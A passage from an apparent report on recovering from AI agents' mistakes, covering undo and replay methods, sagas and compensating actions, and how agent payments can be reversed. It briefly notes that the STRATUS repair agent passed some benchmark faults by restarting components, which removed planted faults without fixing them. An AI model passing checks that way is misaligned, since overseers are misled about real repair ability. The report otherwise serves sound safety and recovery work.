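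Selective repair requires the team to find the affected orders. If each order contains three products and all products sell equally well, the chance that an order contains no wrong price is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The other 27%, about 65 orders, contain at least one wrong price. The real number would probably be higher, because more people would buy a lamp if it were listed at $2.

### When a colleague has edited the same file

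Waghmare and Sufi used small text files to test how three ways of undoing an agent's edit affect work that someone else has done since the edit. The simplest method restores the saved copy regardless of later changes. A more cautious one restores it only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The last is a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's change from later ones and removes only the agent's.

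They ran each method in four situations on four files with different characters and line endings, making 48 observations. All four files gave the same result for each combination of method and situation, so the table has one entry per combination.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
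| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |

In the remaining situation the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it held back the agent's edit.

The simplest method restored the original bytes in every row of the table. A test that only compared the file with its earlier version would count every one as a successful recovery, even where it destroyed a colleague's work. The cautious methods protect that work by leaving the agent's mistake in place until a person fixes it.

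Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in Git and in SQLite, a small database program. In one Git test, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. The usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's, although the contributor's file survived on disk. In one SQLite test, the agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the new row. In both cases, a check for later changes prevented the loss by postponing the undo.

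Another SQLite test suggests how the shop could repair its prices. The agent changed a value, and the recovery command changed it back only if the agent's value was still there. This worked when nobody had changed the database since, or when somebody had changed a different row. If somebody had changed the same row, the command kept the newer value. The shop could set the lamp to $20 only if it still costs $2. If a manager had noticed the error at 11:00 and chosen a sale price of $18, the command would leave that price alone.

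An ordinary database rollback would not have helped, because it cancels only changes that are not yet permanent. The tool under test made each change permanent before returning a result to the agent.

The researchers chose these situations to test specific claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often each problem occurs. Every later edit also finished before the recovery began. On a busy system, someone might change a price between the check and the restoration, and a check that is separate from the write could miss that change.

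### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to help administrators recover from their own mistakes by returning a whole e-mail server to the state it should be in now. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter at 09:00 and it deletes good mail until 15:00. Restoring a copy from before 09:00 would bring back the old filter but lose six hours of messages.

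Their system put a program between the server and its users to record each request before the server handled it. The log therefore included mail that the faulty filter later deleted. To recover, the administrator restored the whole server, including its operating system, from a copy made before the mistake, and then repaired the filter. The system then replayed the recorded requests on the repaired server.

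This works because the log records users' requests rather than the server's changes to its files. Brown and Patterson called these records "verbs" and defined 13 of them, for actions such as delivering a message or creating a folder. If the log had stored the file changes, replaying it would have deleted the good mail again.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen. For example, a user may have read a message that the repaired filter now removes. The system keeps a compact fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message has vanished or changed, the system puts an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox. It ignores messages that appear for the first time, because the replay is meant to recover lost mail.

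Some later actions also depended on what the user had read. If a user deleted a message after reading it, and replay changes its text, the reason for deleting it may no longer hold. The system can cancel the deletion, tell the user and let them decide. If a replayed request refers to a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute inside a folder called "Lost&Found".

When the server rejected a message, Brown and Patterson's system delayed the final notice of failure, typically by four hours, and immediately sent the sender a provisional notice that the server would keep trying. If the administrator fixed the fault before the final notice went out, replay delivered the message. After that, the system refused to deliver the message, because the sender might already have reacted, perhaps by telephoning instead. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend mail that had left for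 other servers.

Replaying a long period of traffic also takes time. With 500 simulated users, the prototype replayed half an hour of peak traffic 29 times faster than it had arrived. With 10,000 users, it was only 1.3 times faster. At that rate, replaying six hours of traffic would take more than four and a half hours, and new mail would have to wait. Most of the delay came from reopening a connection for every request, and better software could reduce it. The tests measured speed and storage, not whether administrators recovered from real mistakes more successfully.

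Replay would be harder for the online shop than for an e-mail server. If the shop replayed the day's orders with the correct prices, it would charge $20 to a customer who had agreed to pay $2. People may accept an apology for a missing message, but they are unlikely to accept a larger charge they never approved. The shop would need its own rule for each kind of request whose result had changed.

### Actions that an agent repeats after a restore

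As with AgentRewind, an agent restored to a checkpoint may repeat an outside action that it no longer remembers. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes while fetching the receipt. The software restores the agent to the moment before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Payment services commonly handle repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that a program attaches to a request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns the same result if the request arrives again. If the key is the same but the details differ, Stripe returns an error. A program that loses its connection can therefore resend a payment request with the same key without paying twice.

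The key doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent makes up a new key after a restore. In the example, the agent gave the two transfers different random reference numbers, so the bank treated them as two payments. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced duplicate transfers, and none of the ten trials without one did. They conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different requests after a restore, which is a strong claim to base on ten trials with one model. Still, if the model makes up a new reference number each time, it will hardly ever match the earlier one.

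It is safer for the program around the model to create the key and store it where the restore won't change it. For a refund, the program could build the key from the order number, so a second attempt has the same key even if the model words its request differently.

Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a repeated request as new. The billing company Chargebee recognises a repeat for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If an agent crashes on Friday afternoon and someone resumes it on Monday, reusing the same key may not prevent a second payment, so the agent should first check whether the first payment went through.

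Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same thing as a logged action, the agent would receive the old result and nothing would run. If it differed, say because a payment was going to someone else, the system would block the request until someone confirmed that a new action was intended. They had not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

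A restore can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. If the agent uses the token and is then restored to just after the approval, it still has the token but has no record of using it. In the researchers' test, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens refused it.

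The software that runs agents doesn't reliably keep a resumed run from repeating completed steps. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five widely used frameworks for building agents, using simple programs in place of language models. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run will not repeat completed work, but in the test it did. LangGraph didn't repeat finished steps after a pause for human input, but it did after a crash, although its documentation suggests otherwise. LlamaIndex Workflows comes with a warning that some steps will run again and that developers should make them safe to repeat.

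Khan also found that LangGraph could fail to act on a person's change of mind. In one test, the program paused for approval, received a yes and continued. When Khan returned to the same checkpoint and answered no, LangGraph stored the new answer but acted on the old one. In another test, two machines resumed the same paused run at once, and the approved action happened twice in each of ten trials. These faults are in particular versions, and Khan has built fixes for both. A team that hasn't tested its own version can't assume that going back and answering differently will change what the agent does.

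### Beliefs that are no longer true

An agent's notes from an abandoned attempt may describe changes that a restore has undone. For example, the note "the settings file is fixed" is false once the old file is back.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to sort these notes. It keeps lessons about how the environment works and a history of earlier attempts, but leaves out claims about the agent's current situation. On 271 text-based science tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% when it could both restore earlier states and keep its notes, 70.5% with notes alone and 69.4% with restoration alone. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, the full system completed 36.7%, against 35.4% with restoration alone, a difference of three or four tasks.

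An agent can keep a false belief even after a rollback undoes the mistake that caused it. In a simulated house, one agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and because it could hold only one object, it couldn't pick up a cloth when it found one. The simulation reported only "Nothing happens", and the agent recorded in its notes that the cloth could not be picked up. The first rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth went back far enough to empty its hand, but the agent picked up the towel again and still avoided the cloth because of its notes. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks, with the task unfinished.

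The opposite problem arises when a restore resets the agent but not the outside world, which has changed since the checkpoint. If someone restores the shop's agent at 15:00 to a checkpoint from 09:00, its context may still list 12 lamps that customers have since bought, and may have no record of e-mails the agent sent at noon. Before acting, the agent needs to check the current stock, orders and sent mail, and update its old figures.

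### How long a team has

The deadline for a full restore depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed and how fast other changes accumulate. For the shop, suppose that staff need five minutes to re-enter a lost order and five minutes to correct an order with a wrong price. An engineer also needs two hours to write and test a selective repair, however many orders there are. If the team finds the mistake after t hours, the work in minutes is

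full restore: 40 × t × 5 = 200t

selective repair: 120 + 40 × t × 0.27 × 5 = 120 + 54t

A full restore and a selective repair take the same amount of work when t is about 0.82 hours, or 49 minutes. Before roughly 09:50, it takes less work to restore everything and re-enter the few lost orders. By 15:00, a full restore takes 20 hours of work and a selective repair about seven and a half. If the shop took 400 orders an hour, a full restore would take less work only for about the first five minutes.

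Each system that has copied the wrong prices adds to the work of rolling back. The shop's accounts, warehouse software and advertising may all hold the $2 price by the afternoon. If the team restores only the shop's database, the warehouse will have orders that are missing from it. With four systems that all exchange data, there are six pairs to compare. Google's *Data Integrity* describes this problem for applications that back up several data stores separately, where engineers must work out how restored data in one store relates to live data in another. Keeping several synchronised copies of a database doesn't help, since the error usually reaches all of them before anyone can stop it.

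The retention period sets a later but firmer limit. Once it ends, the team has to work out the old prices from other evidence, such as invoices. Even before then, the team often has fewer restore points to choose from. Brown and Patterson's storage could hold only 31 snapshots, so it kept up to 20 from the past day and spread the rest over as much as a month. If a mistake was found after three weeks, the nearest restore point might therefore be days away from it.

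Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most difficult involved small-scale corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. Even if a team had a copy from before the damage, it would usually have to merge the recovered data with everything that had changed since.

A team can gain time by stopping new changes as soon as it suspects a mistake. Closing the shop's checkout for half an hour loses some sales, but no further orders accumulate while the team investigates. Checking the agent's work sooner helps even more. At 09:30, a program could compare the new price list with the previous day's and find that a tenth of the prices had fallen by 90%. Only 20 orders would have arrived by then, and restoring the whole database would still be the quickest repair.

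## Can a later action make up for one that cannot be undone?

When a full restore would destroy too much later work, a team has to correct a mistake with new actions, such as refunds and cancellations. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to prepare such corrections before a task begins, and several designers of AI agents have adopted their method.

### How a saga works

A database usually protects a group of related changes by treating them as a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. It may also lock the records involved until the transaction ends, which keeps other users from acting on half-finished work. Locking is fine for a bank transfer that takes a few milliseconds, but a task that lasts an hour could keep other users waiting that long.

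Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each transaction takes effect and releases its records as soon as it finishes. Every transaction except the last has a compensating transaction, C, that offsets its effects. The database then guarantees that one of two sequences will happen. Either the whole task succeeds,

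T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or it stops after some step j before the end, and the compensations run in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The last transaction needs no compensation because the task is complete once it takes effect. Compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that opened a customer account and made a purchase through it has to cancel the purchase before closing the account. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that exact reverse order isn't always necessary, and that some compensations can run at the same time.

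Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system retries the failed step, or resumes from a saved point, and continues to the end. A task can use both. The *Saga pattern* entry in arc42's online guide for software architects puts the steps that have a compensation first. The "pivot" comes next, and after it the saga can only go forward. Any steps after the pivot should be ones that will eventually succeed if the system keeps retrying them.

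Because each transaction releases its records early, other people can see and act on the intermediate states. Suppose a saga books a hotel's last room at 10:00 and cancels the booking at 10:20. A traveller who looked at 10:10 saw a full hotel and may have booked elsewhere. The compensation makes the room available again, but it doesn't undo any booking the traveller made elsewhere.

### A trip that falls through

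Suppose a travel agency's AI agent arranges a weekend away for a customer and three friends. It pays the airline and the hotel from the agency's account, charges the customer's card, and then e-mails the friends the flight times and the hotel's address.

| Step | Compensation | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: buy four airline tickets for $800 | Cancel the tickets | $100 fee |
| T₂: book two hotel rooms for $600 | Cancel the rooms | $50 fee |
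| T₃: charge the customer $1,400 | Refund the charge | $40 in card fees |
| T₄: e-mail the three friends | None | |

The bank declines the card at T₃, and the customer has no other card. The charge never took effect, so the system runs only C₂ and then C₁.

| | Before the task | When the card fails | After compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's account | $5,000 | $3,600 | $4,850 |
| Airline tickets | None | Four | Four, cancelled |
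| Hotel rooms | None | Two | Two, cancelled |
| Charge to the customer | None | None | None |
| What the friends have heard | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The agency has lost $150. The airline and the hotel still have records of the cancelled bookings, and for a while nobody else could buy those seats. If the customer returns the next day with a working card, the fare may have gone up.

The result would be worse if the agent sent the e-mail before charging the card. By the time it sent a correction, one friend might have bought a $90 train ticket to the airport and another might have turned down a weekend shift. The correction would prevent further losses but wouldn't repay either friend.

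If the e-mail step comes last, the mail service could instead fail after delivering two of the three messages. Cancelling a $1,400 trip over one missing e-mail would be absurd, so the agent should recover forward by resending the third message.

A short calculation shows why the point of no return belongs late in the sequence. Let pᵢ be the chance that step i fails and fᵢ the cost of compensating for it. If step i comes just before step j, the system pays fᵢ when i succeeds and j fails, which happens with probability (1 − pᵢ) × pⱼ. In the opposite order, it pays fⱼ with probability (1 − pⱼ) × pᵢ. Putting i first is therefore cheaper when

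fᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ < fⱼ × (1 − pⱼ) ÷ pⱼ

A step that nothing can compensate for has an infinite f, so it should come after every step that might still fail. Steps that are certain to eventually succeed have a p of zero and can safely follow it. This is the order arc42 recommends.

For the trip, suppose the ticket purchase fails 2% of the time, the hotel booking 10% and the card 5%, all independently. In the original order, the agency loses an average of 0.98 × 0.10 × $100 + 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.05 × $150, or about $16.40 per attempted trip. The formula puts the hotel first, then the card, then the tickets, which reduces the average loss to 0.90 × 0.05 × $50 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02 × $90, or about $3.80.

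The steps can't always go in the order that makes a failure easiest to compensate for. For instance, the agent can't choose the hotel dates without knowing which flights are available. But it can search for flights first and buy them later, since a search leaves nothing to compensate for.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply sagas to language models. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. Language models plan the trip, and the user approves the plan. The system then makes five bookings in sequence, each with its own cancellation. If the return flight is no longer available, the system cancels earlier bookings under each company's policy, replans the affected part and asks the user to approve the new plan.

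A log outside the model stores the confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and dependencies between bookings. Without it, a model that lost track of an earlier step in a long conversation might be unable to identify what to cancel.

Chang and Geng's experiments used four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, not this trip. In one, a traffic alert arrives at 1 p.m., after a driver, Pat, has collected two wedding guests from the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 responded with a schedule in which Pat left the wedding venue for the airport at 1:05, as if the earlier journey had not happened. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent such errors by keeping a fixed record of completed actions.

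SagaLLM reports example schedules rather than success rates, and its test problems involved no real bookings to cancel. The experiments therefore support keeping a record outside the model, but provide little evidence about whether compensation works. Kang and colleagues later tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations with six models in three kinds of customer-service work. Average task scores rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and task type and fell in the other 11. Those scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm the compensations repaired.

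### An agent that undoes failed repairs

There is better evidence from the repair of cloud services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system in which separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. If the repair makes matters worse, an undo agent reverses it. The system measures the state of the service with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

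The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts towards severity. STRATUS records the state of the service and runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, it keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent works back through the list of commands, restoring each affected part. In one example, a repair installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent brings severity back to 15, and the repair agent can try something else.

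STRATUS mostly relies on restoration rather than compensation, because it refuses commands that have no known undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 simulated cloud faults, using the model GPT-4o.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
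| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Failed attempts often left the service harder to repair, so repeated attempts helped little unless the system first cleared away the effects of the earlier ones. The sample was small, though, at 13 faults. On another set of 18, STRATUS repaired half, but in eight of the 18 it exploited the fact that restarting the failed parts removed the planted fault. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

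Chen and colleagues also prove that severity never rises above its starting level in any "externally visible" state, meaning any state that other agents see between repair attempts. STRATUS locks out other agents during a repair, but not customers, so a customer who used the service during the failed repair in the example could still have experienced a severity of 30. The proof also assumes that undo is exact, which Chen and colleagues concede is hard to achieve when a repair affects outside systems.

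A newer and harder test, *SRE-Marathon* (2026), gives agents a continuing stream of overlapping faults. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often found the faulty part but rarely repaired it in time as the load increased. Several companies already use agents to help with faults in live services, but according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), every report of this use comes from the company that built the agent.

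### When the agent makes up the steps as it goes

In a classic saga, people who know the process write the compensations before anything runs. An agent, however, usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that to write recovery code for such an agent, a developer would have to anticipate every path it could take. The paper also criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose each compensation and fill in its details, since the model can get either wrong.

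The RAC system deals with the unpredictable order of tool calls by recording each call as it happens. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates for each completed step. It therefore needs one compensating action for each tool, however many paths the agent might take.

The people who make the tools can supply those compensations. The description of a "book flight" tool can list "cancel flight" as its compensation and specify that cancelling requires the confirmation number from the booking. If a tool has no such description, RAC looks for one from the developer who built the agent, and if there is none, it uses a model to work out the compensation. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods based on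 language models, in both time and the amount of text the models processed.

The tool's maker can supply a remedy for each step and test it in advance, for example by booking a flight in a practice account, cancelling it and checking the refund. This addresses much of the worry about improvised remedies while still letting the agent choose its own route. It also follows Zhai and colleagues' advice to give tools a built-in way to cancel.

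Compensating with a later action works best for tools that do one thing. A coding agent often uses a shell, and no single action can reverse every shell command. Few existing tools seem to support compensation or reversal either. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, only 49 of the 203 tools that change something were rated restorable or compensable.

RAC assumes that tools with no known compensation have no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption that may need more work. This is risky because the tools least likely to have a compensation include those whose effects are hardest to reverse. If the travel agency's e-mail tool had no listed compensation, RAC would proceed as if the agent had never sent the message. STRATUS's rule of refusing such actions is safer, but it would prevent the agent from e-mailing the friends at all.

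### Remedies that fail or that others must accept

A compensation is an action, so it can fail. Suppose the last of the five bookings on the Berlin trip fails and the other four must be cancelled. If each cancellation works 98% of the time, the chance that all four work is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so roughly one failed trip in 13 would leave something booked. Trying again helps if the hotel's website is down, but not if the cancellation deadline has passed.

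According to its published pseudocode, RAC stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. If the hotel cancellation failed in the weekend example, RAC would not try to cancel the airline tickets, although the airline might have accepted. Someone at the agency would have to deal with both bookings.

The agent may also lack permission to carry out the remedy. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents can do, treats every compensation as a new action that needs its own authorization. This is sensible because a tool that cancels flights can also do damage. But an agent's permissions may have expired by the time someone discovers the mistake, and the survey *Always-On Agents* found no work that tests recovery in this situation.

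Other agents may also have acted in response to the original step. If one agent cancels a flight after another has booked a rental car to match it, somebody has to cancel the car too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

Many remedies also depend on the person affected. Cancelling an airline ticket is straightforward because the airline set the terms before the sale, but an improvised remedy has no agreed terms. Suppose the agent gives a customer the wrong departure time, the customer misses a sister's wedding, and the agent offers a $20 voucher as an apology. The customer probably won't consider that enough. RAC marks a step as compensated when the compensating tool call succeeds, so its log would record that the customer received the voucher,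 but not whether the customer was satisfied.

### Harm that no later action offsets

No later action can repair a disclosure, however well the tool's maker prepares. If the agent e-mailed the travellers' passport scans to the wrong address, the agency could pay for new passports but could not ensure that the recipient kept no copy of the scans.

Before SagaLLM and STRATUS appeared, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to handle such cases. It proposed that people check the results of an agent's actions instead of approving each one in advance, with two safeguards to reduce the risk. The software offers an undo where it can, for instance by saving a copy of an e-mail before deleting it. For actions that nobody can undo, it limits the agent's permissions to what the user is willing to risk, which the paper calls "damage confinement". A user might accept that a pizza could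 go to the wrong address but refuse the agent access to a bank account.

Confinement protects people by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can read e-mail but not send it cannot leak the passport scans by e-mail, but it also cannot e-mail the friends to tell them when to be at the airport. Patil and colleagues also count deleting a sent Slack message as an undo, but someone may already have read the message, as with a public post.

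*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that a system classify actions in advance by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorization for the last group. If the agency asked an employee for that authorization, the agent could book the weekend and charge the card by itself, then wait before sending the e-mail. By then the bookings would be final, and the employee would only have to check that one e-mail for the right addresses and attachments.

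## Can a payment made by an agent be taken back?

A buyer can often get a card payment back months later, because card networks let the buyer's bank reclaim money from the seller under certain conditions. Those conditions cover dishonest sellers much better than they cover an agent that bought the wrong thing. Zhai and colleagues list settling a payment among irreversible actions, which is true of some ways of paying.

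### How a card payment is reversed

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy ten items online for a new flat, and the agent orders a $180 chair. The shop's bank (the acquirer) asks the buyer's bank (the issuer) to approve the payment. The request passes through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which identifies the issuer and checks the card (Mastercard, *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide*, 2023). The payment then goes through up to five stages.

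| Stage | What happens to the $180 | Who bears the loss if the order was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The issuer reserves it, and the shop can still cancel and release it | Nobody |
| Capture | The shop claims it, usually when it ships the chair, and can cancel only until settlement | The shop, for any delivery costs |
| Settlement | The banks transfer it to the shop, and nobody can cancel the payment any more | The buyer, unless a refund or chargeback follows |
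| Refund | The shop sends it back | The shop or the buyer, for delivery and return costs |
| Chargeback | The issuer takes it back through the network | The shop, unless it successfully contests the claim |

A mistaken payment is easiest to correct between authorization and capture, which is when the shop claims the money. Under Mastercard's rules, a shop usually has up to seven days to do so, or 30 for certain advance holds, according to ChargebackStop's *Mastercard Chargeback Rules*. But the buyer has to notice the mistake and persuade the shop to cancel, and a shop selling downloads may take the money at once.

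A chargeback doesn't need the shop's consent. Visa gives buyers 120 days for most disputes about goods and services, and the shop 30 days to respond, according to Seamless Chex's *Visa Chargeback Rules*. If the goods never arrive, the 120 days run from the expected delivery date, up to a limit of 540 days after the payment. If the chair was due on 1 March and never came, the buyer would have until 29 June. An older notice from Visa, *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, has the same limits for sellers that go bankrupt. Mastercard also allows 120 days for most disputes, and 90 for some technical errors, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit*. These periods are much longer than the seven days of database history that Replit keeps by default.

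### Ten cards with a $200 limit

A buyer can also limit the possible loss in advance by using virtual cards, which are card numbers linked to an ordinary account but with their own restrictions. If the buyer gives the agent ten single-use virtual cards, each capped at $200, the agent can lose at most $2,000, even if the agent misreads every instruction or all ten sellers are frauds.

One card with a $2,000 budget has the same maximum loss, but a single bad purchase could use all of it. Caps that fit the task reduce the maximum. If the ten items should cost about $60 each, a cap of $80 per item leaves room for price changes and limits the total loss to $800.

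The calculation assumes that the agent can't issue itself more cards or pay in some other way. It also assumes that the cap applies to the amount the shop finally charges, which can differ from the amount it first reserves. It leaves out costs that aren't charged to the cards, such as paying a courier to return a sofa.

Stripe offers something similar for agents, called a Shared Payment Token, which lets one named seller charge a buyer without seeing the card number. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* gives an example with a $10 limit that expires after 24 hours. The limit applies to the amount captured. According to Stripe, the limit can also reset at a set interval, so a $200 limit that resets every month allows $2,400 in a year. According to Stripe's *Shared Payment Tokens*, the agent can revoke a token at any time, which prevents further payments but doesn't bring back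 money the seller has already taken.

### Signed mandates

A cap on spending doesn't restrict what an agent buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the user limit both the amount spent and the items bought. Google and Mastercard have both given the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body, designs for recording a buyer's instructions.

AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorized. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may pay. Both refer to the same basket, so an agent cannot use the payment mandate for a different purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to sign them.

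If the user is present, they approve each purchase individually. The shop signs the final basket, and the user approves it on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary software without a language model. If the user will be away, they sign a set of limits beforehand. The agent later signs a particular basket, and the shop's software checks it against the limits before accepting the order. The payment companies check the payment in the same way.

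AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits a user can set, including the permitted shops, the acceptable products and their quantities, a price range, a total budget and an expiry time. If the user wants one pair of shoes and will accept either red or blue, a basket with both pairs fails the check. These checks don't depend on the agent's judgement, because the documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from misleading an agent.

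Some wishes are hard to express this way. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover the number of tickets and the price, but not "close to the main stage". The agent would have to list acceptable tickets individually, or a developer would have to define a new kind of limit, which AP2 allows. A shop that is unsure can also ask the user to come back and confirm.

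There is also no standard limit that restricts an agent to purchases the user can return, although that limit would do the most to make sure a purchase can be undone. A sample basket in the documentation records that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, so a check may be able to use this information.

The agent also writes the mandate that the user signs. If it takes "two tickets" to mean "two pairs" and the user signs without reading, the mandate will record that the user wanted four tickets, and it will be signed evidence against the user's own claim. AP2 describes how to verify mandates in a dispute, but others decide who pays.

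### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

Visa's programme for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, lets cardholders set spending limits, such as $100 for a pair of shoes. Visa says its network checks each agent purchase in real time. A related system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, helps shops verify agents and keep out malicious bots. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent European shops.

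Visa has gone further than Mastercard in writing rules for these purchases. According to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), an article by Chargeflow, which handles disputes for merchants, Visa's rules of 24 October require an agent's provider to verify the cardholder's identity and consent, and to follow only criteria that the cardholder has set. The provider must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days, the usual period for disputes. The rules also make the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider does, but don't create a new dispute procedure.

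Mastercard's Agent Pay admits only registered agents, which pay with tokens instead of card numbers. The company's Verifiable Intent system links the buyer's identity, the instruction and the agent's action in one record. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents in the spring of 2026. Chargeflow notes that Mastercard's published principles for agent purchases also don't cover liability or disputes.

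American Express is the exception, because it has promised to cover agents' errors. It announced its Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026. An executive told This Week in Fintech that the protection applies if the agent is registered and has shared the customer's instruction with the company. For example, if a customer asked for a flight below a certain price, American Express would keep that instruction and could compare it with what the agent bought. The protection gives customers a remedy that the ordinary dispute rules may not.

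OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, built with all three companies, launched on 13 November. Users must approve every payment, usually with a fingerprint or face scan. Spending limits and pre-approved purchases are planned for later. Someone buying ten items would see ten prompts, far fewer than in a long coding session, and each would be about a price and a seller that the person can judge.

### Which mistakes a chargeback covers

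Visa's guide for merchants (2024) lists grounds for a dispute that include undelivered goods, goods that are defective or not as described, counterfeits and misrepresentation. These all concern what the seller did, whereas an agent's mistake usually happens before the seller does anything.

| Mistake | Example | Is a chargeback likely to work? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The agent orders a child's chair, and the shop delivers it | Probably not, unless the shop described it wrongly |
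| Wrong quantity | The agent orders ten chairs, and the shop delivers ten | Probably not, unless the shop sent or charged for more than the agent ordered |
| Fraudulent seller | The agent pays a fake shop, and nothing arrives | Yes, if the buyer claims in time |
| Regret | The agent orders a suitable chair, and the buyer dislikes it | No, though some buyers may present it as a different complaint |

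The shop's return policy is the better remedy if the agent bought the wrong item or the wrong quantity. In the EU and the UK, consumers can also cancel many online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. AP2 requires the shop to check the order against the signed mandate, so a mandate for one chair could improve the buyer's position if the shop accepted an order for ten.

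Card payments protect the buyer best when the shop is fake. The card issuer can reclaim the money through the card network, and if the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank generally bears the loss. The agent's poor judgement in choosing the shop doesn't affect the claim, because the seller failed to deliver.

A purchase can also satisfy every instruction and still be useless. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour for the passenger to clear customs and recheck their bags. The user might argue that a usable ticket was an unwritten requirement, but the airline sold the ticket the agent requested. American Express's protection may not help much either if the instruction it stored included only a route and a price.

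### Does an agent's mistake count as unauthorized?

A buyer might instead argue that they never authorized the purchase. If that argument succeeded, American law would limit the buyer's loss. Regulation Z sets the limit at $50 for credit cards. Regulation E sets it at $50 for debit cards and bank transfers if the consumer reports the problem within two business days, and $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank statement can be liable for the full amount of transfers made after those 60 days. Card networks often waive even these amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

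A payment by an agent is hard to dispute as unauthorized because the buyer gave the agent the card. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, someone who lends a card to a relative is liable for everything the relative buys, even beyond the agreed limit, until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Regulation Z treats a payment as authorized if the person making it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which could include an agent that exceeded its instructions. Under both rules, a payment is unauthorized only if the consumer also got no benefit from it, and a shop could argue that a buyer who received a chair has benefited.

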